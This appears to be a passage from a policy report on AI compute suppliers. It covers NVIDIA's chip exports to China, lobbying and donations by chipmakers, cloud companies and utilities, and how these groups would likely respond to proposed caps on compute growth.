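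As of 4 December, both houses still had to pass the defence bill, and negotiators expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century. Trump could try to have the measures changed or veto the whole bill, but he has supported keeping Blackwell chips out of China, and Congress overrode his veto of an earlier defence bill in January 2021.

### Whether bans protect Huawei

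NVIDIA argues that banning sales of its chips to China removes Huawei's strongest competitor there, and that Huawei could then earn enough to improve its chips and later sell them abroad. Huang repeated this to House members on 1 December. The argument depends on whether China would buy NVIDIA's chips if Washington allowed it, and on whether Huawei could make enough chips to replace them.

China has limited NVIDIA's sales even when the United States permitted them. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and then held up most of the H200s, so Huawei already had much of the protection from competition that NVIDIA warns export controls would give it. Earlier American controls may have persuaded China not to depend on American chips, which would make NVIDIA's warning partly right about the past, but reversing the controls in 2025 and 2026 did not reopen the market.

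Huawei also seems unable to supply all of NVIDIA's potential Chinese customers. Kessler estimated that it could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In the following months, American companies applied to sell China 17 times as many. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell, but the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong alone were three times Kessler's figure. Huawei has probably increased its output since 2025, although Allen said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that China still struggles to make advanced chips because it lacks the equipment. Smuggling also suggests a shortage, because companies would have less reason to risk it if they could buy equally good chips at home.

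If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, extra customers raise its prices before they raise its output. It could invest the additional income, but foreign export controls limit which machines its suppliers can buy. Chip bans therefore increase demand for Huawei's products, while equipment bans limit how many it can produce. After a classified briefing in April, two Republican chairmen said in a joint statement that both kinds of control had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). They support the controls, and the public cannot check the evidence they saw.

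Some evidence supports NVIDIA's view. CSIS wrote in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers were rapidly expanding and would soon compete abroad, and James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market. But that market is mostly closed to foreign chips, so domestic chipmakers could dominate it without making many chips. Brookings expects China to have extraordinary computing power in a decade, which is more plausible than Huawei replacing NVIDIA in the next year or two.

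The argument is stronger against the November rule on renting. Beijing had allowed ByteDance and Tencent to keep H200s outside the mainland, so NVIDIA could still win Chinese customers from Huawei through data centres abroad. Moonshot must now find another source for the compute it had planned to lease. If Huawei can supply the chips, it gains a customer partly because of the American rule. Otherwise, Moonshot will have to train its models with less compute, which is what the rule's supporters want.

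## How these firms gain political influence

Compute suppliers seek influence through lobbyists, trade groups, gifts, campaign money and direct contact with officials. Their reported lobbying spending is tiny compared with their revenue, and research on lobbying finds that the side with more money loses about as often as it wins. Allies in government seem to matter more than money. NVIDIA did best while the president and the Commerce Department took its side, and its worst defeats came just after the quarter in which it spent the most on lobbying.

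### Lobbying budgets

NVIDIA hardly lobbied the US government before 2023. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that its lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and the number of lobbyists on its payroll from four to 34.

Federal filings support the spending figure for 2025. NVIDIA reported spending $3.46 million on lobbying in the first three quarters, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, and $1.44 million in the fourth, according to Quiver Quantitative. In *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, gives a similar total of $4.95 million, up from $640,000 in 2024.

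The staff figure is misleading, because Nvidia's filing for the first quarter of 2026 lists only five in-house lobbyists (Nvidia, 2026). Most of the 34 probably work for outside firms. One of these firms, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, registered ten lobbyists for Nvidia.

NVIDIA reported spending $4.69 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, with $1.29 million in the first quarter, $1.25 million in the second and a record $2.15 million in the third. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) cites a higher figure of $6.04 million from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. If the group added the fees reported by outside lobbying firms to NVIDIA's own total, it may have counted some money twice, because NVIDIA's reports should already include those fees.

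The table compares suppliers' lobbying with their revenue over roughly the same period. Amazon's figure is an estimate. The company spent $17.6 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and slightly less in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Oracle's first-quarter figure comes from Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025), and Southern's from Quartz (2025).

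| Company | Federal lobbying | Revenue | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2025 | $4.95 million | $216 billion | $23 |
| Amazon, 2025 | About $17.5 million | $717 billion | $24 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | $10.1 million | $305 billion | $33 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $16.6 million | $403 billion | $41 |
| Oracle, first quarter of 2025 | $2.5 million | $14 billion | About $180 |
| Southern, first nine months of 2025 | $8.2 million | $23 billion | About $360 |

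NVIDIA's lobbying spending fell to about $16 per $1 million of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, because its revenue grew faster than its lobbying. The comparison is rough, partly because NVIDIA uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes lobbying state governments but leaves out many contacts with federal officials.

Utilities spend far more on lobbying, relative to their size, than technology companies do. They were on track to spend $150 million in 2025, the most since 2010, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025). The technology industry spent $109 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). But much of the utilities' spending has little to do with data centres. Their trade group, EEI, spent $2.56 million in the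 first quarter of 2026 on subjects that included taxes and cybersecurity, according to Legis1 (2026). Amazon and Alphabet also lobby on many other issues, and no company has to break down its lobbying spending by subject.

In the trade section of its filing, NVIDIA lists the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, which would all restrict or complicate its sales. It also reports contacts with both houses of Congress, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies do not have to disclose in a filing which side they take, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, but NVIDIA's public statements leave little doubt about its position on most of these bills.

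Even the largest of these budgets is small compared with what a policy can cost. NVIDIA's $4.5 billion charge over the H20 was about 900 times its lobbying bill for 2025. A year of lobbying would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such charge by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

### Former officials and congressional staff

Four of NVIDIA's five in-house lobbyists used to work for Congress or federal agencies. One was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. The Brownstein team includes a former chief of staff to the Democratic leader in the House and a former deputy chief of staff to the Republican majority leader, according to Legis1.

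Clients pay lobbyists partly for their contacts. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy as before, so the drop suggests how much of their revenue had depended on the connection.

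NVIDIA's lobbying team is still small for the technology industry. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted the lobbyists who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in their 2025 filings: 63 for Microsoft, 48 for Amazon, 45 for Google, 43 for AMD, 38 for EEI, 30 for Oracle and 28 for NVIDIA. Most of these people also lobby on other subjects.

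### Lobbying on data centres

More than 200 organisations lobbied the federal government on data centres between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier (Cama, 2026, *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*). Tanglis and O'Grady, of the consumer group Public Citizen, found that the number of individual lobbyists naming data centres rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025.

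The doubling does not mean that twice as many organisations oppose limits. Cama's count includes advocacy groups, property developers, and unions whose members build data centres. It also includes cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which want to serve data centres without raising other customers' bills. Elizabeth Whitney, who represents such utilities, said almost all her clients were now lobbying on the subject.

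Cama writes that intense lobbying has kept demands for a national moratorium "at bay". The lobbying may have helped, but neither party's congressional leaders had endorsed a moratorium by July, so the bill might have failed even without it.

Some efforts to gain influence do not appear in lobbying disclosures. PJM, the grid operator, develops many of its rules in meetings with power companies, large customers and other interested parties. The Data Center Coalition's representative there is a consulting firm run by Rich Glick, a former chairman of FERC, the federal regulator that oversees PJM. PJM's decisions about who pays for new capacity can affect a data centre's costs as much as a bill in Congress can, but far fewer people follow them.

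### Trade associations

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history. NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, has sat on the SIA's board since 2018. A former SIA official told CBS News that Teter "came to really dominate the association", and that members grew frustrated because it was merely echoing NVIDIA. The official said NVIDIA would not even let the association say that it recognised the government's national security concerns.

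Nvidia replied that Teter "is forthright and engages in respectful back-and-forth" on issues critical to the company. The SIA did not comment. Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) says that belonging to a trade group, or sitting on its board, does not mean that the company agrees with the group's positions.

The former official is anonymous and may have been on the losing side of these arguments. But Chris McGuire, a China expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said on the record that the SIA had strongly opposed bills to tighten chip controls. The SIA might have opposed them even without NVIDIA, because AMD and other chip companies also want to sell to China. NVIDIA probably had more influence on how firmly the SIA opposed controls and how little it conceded.

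A trade group lets a company oppose a popular rule without putting its own name on every statement. This works less well when members disagree. For example, NVIDIA and Microsoft both belong to the Information Technology Industry Council but took opposite sides on the GAIN AI Act.

The suppliers have had a cross-industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, since November 2025. Its members include Microsoft, Google, Meta, Duke Energy, ExxonMobil and the data-centre company QTS. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves lead it. The members could all oppose a ban on construction, but they would find it harder to agree on who should pay for the grid.

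### Access to officials and the president

Jensen Huang met President Trump on 3 December 2025 and then spoke privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Huang said he had discussed export controls with Trump. Five days later, Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China. Senator Mike Rounds called the committee members' discussion with Huang healthy, but Senator John Kennedy remained sceptical.

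Huang also had less formal contact with the president. The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops Bombshell About His Ballroom Donation* reports an account of Huang's closed-door testimony of 1 December 2026 by Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat. According to Meeks, Huang said that Trump first wanted 50% of the H200 revenue and that he negotiated Trump down to 25%. Huang also acknowledged that he regularly deleted his messages, including those with Trump. On sales of $2.4 billion, the difference would be $600 million, so this one negotiation could have saved NVIDIA more than it would spend on lobbying in a century at its 2025 rate.

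Two people familiar with Teter's calls told CBS News that he also phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler, sometimes several times a day. An anonymous former department official said colleagues believed the calls had shifted the agency's priority from national security to NVIDIA's success. Kessler already favoured exports to trusted countries, however, so the calls may have strengthened his views rather than changed them.

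Huang and Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, also sit on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that monitors corporate influence on government. The council can only advise, but it gives its members a regular reason to speak with the White House.

### The ballroom donation

NVIDIA pledged $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, about five times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. Huang told lawmakers that the White House had asked for the money. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026) reports that documents date the pledge to October 2025, after the government had licensed H20 sales but before Trump announced the H200 decision. NVIDIA had asked to remain anonymous.

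At the Senate hearing two days after that testimony, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested the donation had helped NVIDIA get what it wanted. She also cited a $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million for a dinner with him at Mar-a-Lago (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She said Trump still owned tens of millions of dollars of NVIDIA stock.

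NVIDIA denies that the donation was part of any exchange. Finkle (2025), its vice-president for external affairs, had told Warren in a letter that the donation was "purely charitable" and went to a nonpartisan trust. Huang told the hearing that the money was for "the United States ballroom", not Trump's, according to Republic World's *Jensen Huang Denies Trump Helped His Return as Nvidia CEO*.

Nobody has published evidence that Trump approved the H200 sales in return for the donation. The timing fits such an exchange, but NVIDIA may also have donated because it needs licences and had good reason not to refuse a request from the president who controls them. If so, the donation shows the White House's power over NVIDIA at least as much as the company's power over the White House. The request still creates a conflict of interest, because companies that want favourable decisions may feel they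 have to pay.

### Campaign money

NVIDIA set up its own political action committee (PAC) only in August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*. Employees may each give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, and it plans to support candidates of both parties. The law limits the PAC to giving each candidate $5,000 per election. Donations of that size can help NVIDIA's executives meet members of Congress but are unlikely to decide a race.

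Such donations guarantee little. The SIA's committee gave its largest recipient, McCaul, $11,000 between 2016 and 2026, yet he has long favoured strict export controls on China. It also gave $2,500 to Meeks, who questioned Huang about the ballroom donation.

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best-known one in the AI industry, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. No chipmaker, large cloud company or utility was among the main donors it named at the time. Meta has set aside $65 million for state elections, but it mostly uses its compute for its own products rather than selling it. Suppliers may also give to nonprofit groups that do not have to name their donors, so some of their donations could be missing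 from public records.

Suppliers have less need to fund advertisements for candidates who oppose AI regulation if AI developers and investors already do. They can free ride, as Olson described, because a company like NVIDIA benefits when such a candidate wins, whoever paid for the advertisements.

### Technical expertise

Officials often depend on companies to tell them what a rule would do. The Business Times reports that both parties think the government's export-control agency has too few experts. For example, officials could not easily test the industry's claim that tracking chips might be infeasible. NVIDIA itself later announced plans to require tracking software. Utilities have a similar advantage because state commissions rely heavily on the utilities' demand forecasts.

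The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff explained why this kind of help matters in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). In their model, legislators have too little time and staff to pursue all their goals. Lobbyists provide research, draft text and information about other legislators' plans. They give most of this help to legislators who already agree with them, because opponents would not use it.

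Lobbyists can affect what a representative does without changing the representative's views. Suppose a representative already dislikes a chip-tracking bill, but preparing an amendment would take 100 hours of staff time and the office can spare only 40. If NVIDIA's lobbyists do the other 60 hours of work, the representative can offer the amendment.

This explains why a company might hire technical experts and former committee staff instead of trying to win votes with donations. It also means that lobbying depends on having allies to help. Huang's meeting with the Republican senators fits the model less well, because he was partly trying to persuade sceptics.

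### Jobs and tax revenue

A data centre gives local officials a reason to support its owner even if nobody lobbies them. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that they provided up to 31% of local government revenue in the five places it examined that had established data centre industries. A county that pays for its schools with this revenue would be reluctant to support a ban.

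The case based on jobs is weaker. The commission found that a typical large data centre employs about 50 people full time, although its construction may need 1,500 workers at its peak. Construction unions therefore have a strong interest in more building, while most residents gain mainly through taxes. Virginia also gives up some revenue through its sales-tax exemption for data centres, which cost the state about $928 million in fiscal 2023.

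Trump said in July 2026 that "smart communities" want data centres because of the jobs. Voters in the local ballot measures that November mostly disagreed. Tax revenue may influence county officials, who must balance a budget, more than it influences residents who worry about noise and electricity bills.

NVIDIA employs relatively few people in most congressional districts, so it talks about national industry rather than local jobs. In October 2025, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters that all his conversations with Trump were about American manufacturing, according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is Trump's biggest ally in tech*. Huang and Trump discussed chip exports when they met in December.

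### Whether lobbying works

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He expected them to seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors and limits on substitute products. In one test, he examined the weight limits US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier loads, while railways wanted tight limits on trucks that competed with them.

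Stigler's theory fits the hyperscalers better than NVIDIA. Microsoft supported licences and security standards that smaller cloud providers would find harder to meet, and the GAIN AI Act would have given it better access to chips. NVIDIA has mostly tried to stop regulation. The theory also does not easily explain rules that an industry clearly did not want, such as local bans on data centres, unless the industry's opponents were better organised.

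Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tested the effect of money more directly in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They identified 98 issues by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on, then interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for up to four years between 1999 and 2002. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, while support from senior government officials predicted success much better.

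Money can bring political influence even when its effect on current disputes is hard to see. Existing policy already reflects wealthy groups' earlier victories, so they only have to defend it. Rich and poor organisations also often join the same side, so money is spread more evenly between the two sides of a dispute than among individual organisations. The advantage of defending existing policy helps compute suppliers until a government adopts a limit, after which it helps those who want to keep the limit.

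Lobbying can be worth the expense even if it has only a small effect on policy. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated that lobbying only slightly changed the chances of energy bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008 becoming law, but that companies earned an average return of more than 130% because the policies were worth so much to them. NVIDIA has more at stake relative to its lobbying spending than most companies, so it could rationally lobby even if it expected to lose most disputes.

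AI lobbying has been studied much less. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said that companies influence which issues governments discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews help identify channels of influence but cannot measure how much any of them changed a policy. Tanglis and O'Grady count lobbyists carefully, but their count cannot establish their claim that the surge in lobbyists has throttled federal AI regulation.

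### Wins and losses in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Outcome | Result for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Loss for NVIDIA |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | Win for chipmakers and cloud companies |
| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 | Win for NVIDIA |
| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act left out of the defence bill | Win for NVIDIA, loss for Microsoft and Amazon |
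| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | Win for NVIDIA and AMD |
| July 2026 | New York's pause on permits | Loss for data-centre developers |
| November 2026 | Local ballot measures | Loss for data-centre developers |
| November 2026 | Rule on renting chips abroad | Loss for NVIDIA and clouds with Chinese customers |
| December 2026 | Agreement to add three export bills to the defence bill | Probable loss for chipmakers and equipment makers |

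These results do not track lobbying budgets. NVIDIA cut its lobbying spending from $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.4 million in the fourth, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), yet it won twice that December. It spent a record amount in the third quarter of 2026 and then lost badly. Lobbying probably did not cause the losses. Companies tend to spend more when they see a threat coming, so the same threat can explain both the high spending and the defeat.

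Other events could explain many of the outcomes. The diffusion rule was rescinded after a change of president, the H20 decision came during trade talks, and the new export bills gained support after the Megaspeed scandal. The table also contains only public disputes, so it would omit any case in which a supplier persuaded officials to drop an idea before they announced it.

The GAIN AI Act failed because Congress did nothing, which Baumgartner found to be the most common result whoever lobbies. The H20 and H200 decisions are stronger evidence of influence, because they changed existing policy in NVIDIA's favour and Huang had spoken to Trump shortly before each one. But Trump's support did not always protect NVIDIA. In November 2026, his administration restricted chip rentals while he was still defending Huang.

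## How each group would probably respond to a cap on compute growth

Chipmakers, Oracle and the neoclouds would probably unite against a cap that slowed the growth of all compute. The largest cloud companies might accept one if they received free permits. A ceiling on the size of training runs would not affect most suppliers' sales, so few would spend much to defeat it. No compute supplier has yet faced a growth cap, so these predictions rest on the firms' finances, their conduct in other disputes and a few public statements.

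### Statements on slowing AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates his plan, in which companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported some form of pacing.

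When CBS News asked NVIDIA's Jensen Huang whether AI progress should slow down, he answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that NVIDIA would never deliver an unsafe product. He had also suggested that warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks double as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao's *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (2026). Huang's own reassurances deserve the same suspicion because NVIDIA earns more when AI grows faster.

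Weeks before the CBS interview, Huang had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. His CBS statement may not contradict this one, although *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) presents the two as opposites. Huang first left the decision to each company, then on CBS rejected a slowdown of the whole industry. He could hold both views and oppose any legal limit.

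Google and Microsoft have also proposed AI rules, but their proposals are less detailed and contain fewer explicit limits than Amodei's, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The earnings and past conduct of Amazon, Oracle, TSMC and the electricity companies are a better guide to how they would respond to a cap than anything they have said about pacing.

Supporting pacing is also different from supporting limits on compute. Amodei's November proposals include safety tests that could block a model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A laboratory could take all these steps while renting more chips every month.

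Suppliers could argue that a cap on compute growth would slow chip sales more than it slowed AI. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). For that reason, the employee preferred perplexity to compute as a measure. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but that developers could game them.

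Companies' lobbying also differs from what their executives write. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said Anthropic had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws. If so, even Anthropic, which has the most detailed pacing proposal of any developer, has yet to lobby for it.

### Proposed limits on training

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

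The House bill's pause generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

A data centre with 50,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform 10^25 operations in about six days, so the pause would stop far more than a few record-breaking runs. It would apparently let companies keep serving models already released, which would protect much of the demand for inference. But the ban on fine-tuning could affect ordinary cloud customers. For example, a bank that rented chips to adapt a large open model to its own documents would have to stop if the bill covered that model.

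The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. A fixed yearly increase during the pause would turn the threshold into a cap on the growth of training runs. After the pause, the most advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, so the threshold would trigger a review. The cost to suppliers would therefore depend heavily on how long the government took to staff a new department and write its rules.

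The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes doubts that all Democrats would vote for it, and President Trump could veto it.

A milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) of September 2025, sets 10^26 operations as the threshold at which a model needs a government evaluation. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, but a developer that complied could keep buying chips.

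Other proposals limit what laboratories do with their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company spend at most 15% of its compute on making models more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. In an invented example with a slightly looser limit, capabilities research falls from 64% of a laboratory's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

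Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. They expect to need stronger measures afterwards. AI Futures Project has suggested a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Neither proposal limits how many chips a company may own.

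Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that companies could evade them fairly easily. He contrasts them with safety tests that a model must pass before development continues and with direct limits on how fast capabilities may advance. Both alternatives would affect suppliers only indirectly, for example if a laboratory postponed an order because it could not yet train the model it wanted.

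### How much each design would cut purchases

Suppose again that compute would double each year without a cap and that owners retire 20% of the stock. The world starts with 100 units, 30 of which train frontier models. As before, customers would buy 120 units in the first year if there were no cap, and 70 if a cap limited the growth of all compute to 50%.

If a cap limited growth in frontier training alone to 50%, training would grow from 30 to 45 units while other uses grew from 70 to 140. Purchases would be 105 units, but would stay at 120 if inference used the 15 units that training no longer could.

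| Units purchased | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Training capped, inference uses the freed capacity | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Training capped, other uses grow as before | 105 | 200 | 383 |
| All compute capped | 70 | 105 | 158 |

The loss from capping all compute grows from 42% in the first year to 67% in the third, while the loss from capping only training grows from 13% to 20%. Capping only training can never cause a loss above 30% in this example, because training was 30% of the compute to begin with.

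In the quarter to October 2026, the training cap would have cost NVIDIA about $13 billion in data-centre sales, less than a third of the $45 billion it would have lost under the total cap.

The 30% share is illustrative and may be too high. If the five largest frontier developers all split their compute between research and inference as evenly as OpenAI did in 2025, Epoch AI's estimates imply that their research used less than a quarter of the world's total compute, and that their final training runs used much less. With a 10% training share, the training cap would cut first-year purchases only to 115.

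Frontier training's share of the world's compute could also rise. If it reached 60%, the training cap would cut purchases to 90, and chipmakers would probably fight the cap much harder.

### Whether inference would use the freed chips

A laboratory that is not allowed to use its chips for research can offer them to customers, but may have to lower its prices. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute available for customers grows from 19 units to 51. If a price cut of 39% sold all of it, the laboratory's revenue from customers would rise by 64%. If selling it all required a cut of more than 63%, the laboratory would earn less from 51 units than it had from 19 and would have little reason to order more chips.

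Compute is scarce enough that cloud companies have been raising rents even for old chips, which suggests that inference could use a lot of the freed capacity. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference without any law requiring it. Leicht adds that cynics might attribute this to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

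The effect on chip sales over several years is less certain. Customers buy more inference partly because models keep improving, so a cap on training compute that slowed improvement could eventually reduce demand for inference too. Chip purchases might then fall below the 105 units in the example. Chipmakers therefore have some reason to oppose a cap on training compute even if it costs them nothing at first.

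### Spending and electricity under a cap

Better chips let compute grow faster than spending, so a cap on operations could reduce chipmakers' revenue even while it allowed more compute. In the example, buyers purchased 60 units of compute in the year before the cap and would purchase 70 in its first year. If each year's new chips perform 40% more operations per dollar than the last year's, buyers would get 17% more computing power in that first year but spend 17% less. After that, the computing power they buy would grow by 50% a year, but their spending would grow by only about 7%.

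A cap that sounds generous when measured in operations could end the rapid revenue growth that NVIDIA has promised its shareholders. However, chipmakers could try to raise prices, and the real rate of improvement may differ from 40%.

Electric utilities would face a similar problem if new chips also performed 40% more operations per watt each year. If owners retired their oldest chips first, power use would rise by 30% in the first year of the cap, 18% in the second and about 8% in the third. Without a cap, it would rise by 66% in the first year. Existing power plants would stay busy, but utilities increase their profit by building new ones, and they would have much less reason to build.

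A cap measured in gigawatts would suit chipmakers better and let utilities plan for a known amount of new demand. Both groups would probably ask for this kind of cap if they thought they could not prevent one.

### Who gains from scarcity

Under a national cap with tradable permits, the government would fix the total amount of compute, and companies would buy and sell the right to run it. Suppose one unit costs $100 a year to own and run, including a normal profit, and competition keeps the rent at $100. If the cap leaves users with 150 units instead of 200 and they bid the rent up to $140, a permit for one unit is worth $40 a year, and all 150 are worth $6,000.

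Whoever receives the permits gets this money. If the government auctioned the permits, it would get most of the money. If it gave them away in proportion to the compute each company already had, a hyperscaler with 40 units would receive 60 permits worth $2,400 a year. A neocloud with 5 units and contracts to run 14 would receive 7.5 permits and have to pay $260 a year for the other 6.5.

Customers with fixed-price contracts would keep some of the gain until those contracts ended.

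Europe's carbon market is a precedent for free permits, since from 2005 governments gave electricity generators most of the permits they needed for their emissions. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006) that generators in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100% of the permits' market value in their prices, even though they had received the permits for free. A limit on an industry can thus raise the profits of established companies.

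Even a chipmaker could gain if the government licensed the sale of chips and gave the licences to existing sellers. In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year and divided the quota among its carmakers. They charged American buyers more and kept the difference.

Suppose a chip provides one unit of compute for five years, sells for $300 and costs $75 to make. If the higher rent lasted all five years, a buyer could pay up to $200 more for the chip. The chipmaker would make a profit of $29,750 from selling 70 chips at $500, compared with $27,000 from selling 120 at $300. But a government would have little reason to give NVIDIA such a valuable licence, and NVIDIA would still lose the growth in later years.

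### Predictions for four designs

| Group | Cap on the largest training run | Cap on each firm's total | National cap with tradable permits | Cap looser than supply allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and other chip designers | Mild opposition | Strong opposition | Strong opposition | Opposition, mostly in private |
| Foundries, memory and equipment makers | Little reaction | Opposition through trade groups | Opposition through trade groups | Little reaction |
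| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Divided | Opposition | Bargaining over permits | Possible acceptance |
| Oracle and neoclouds | Mild opposition | Strongest opposition | Opposition unless permits cover contracted sites | Opposition from those growing fastest |
| Regulated utilities | Neutral | Requests to protect signed contracts | Requests to protect signed contracts | Neutral |
| Merchant generators | Neutral | Quiet opposition | Quiet opposition | Neutral |

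The safest of these predictions is that NVIDIA would oppose any cap that reduced total compute, because it has already ordered components for growth that such a cap would forbid. The prediction would be wrong if NVIDIA endorsed the cap without getting something large in return, such as free licences to sell chips or permission to export more of them.

It is less certain how hard NVIDIA would fight a ceiling on the largest training run. It would lose little in direct sales, and many small AI companies would still need chips. But it also depends on frontier laboratories as customers and investments. If NVIDIA lobbied as hard against the ceiling as against a cap on total compute, it would probably be more worried about the laboratories or later limits than about lost sales.

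AMD and Broadcom would probably side with NVIDIA against a total cap, even though they have a chance to gain market share. If either supported a cap that NVIDIA opposed, that would suggest it cared more about weakening NVIDIA than about growing the overall market.

#### Chip factories and their suppliers

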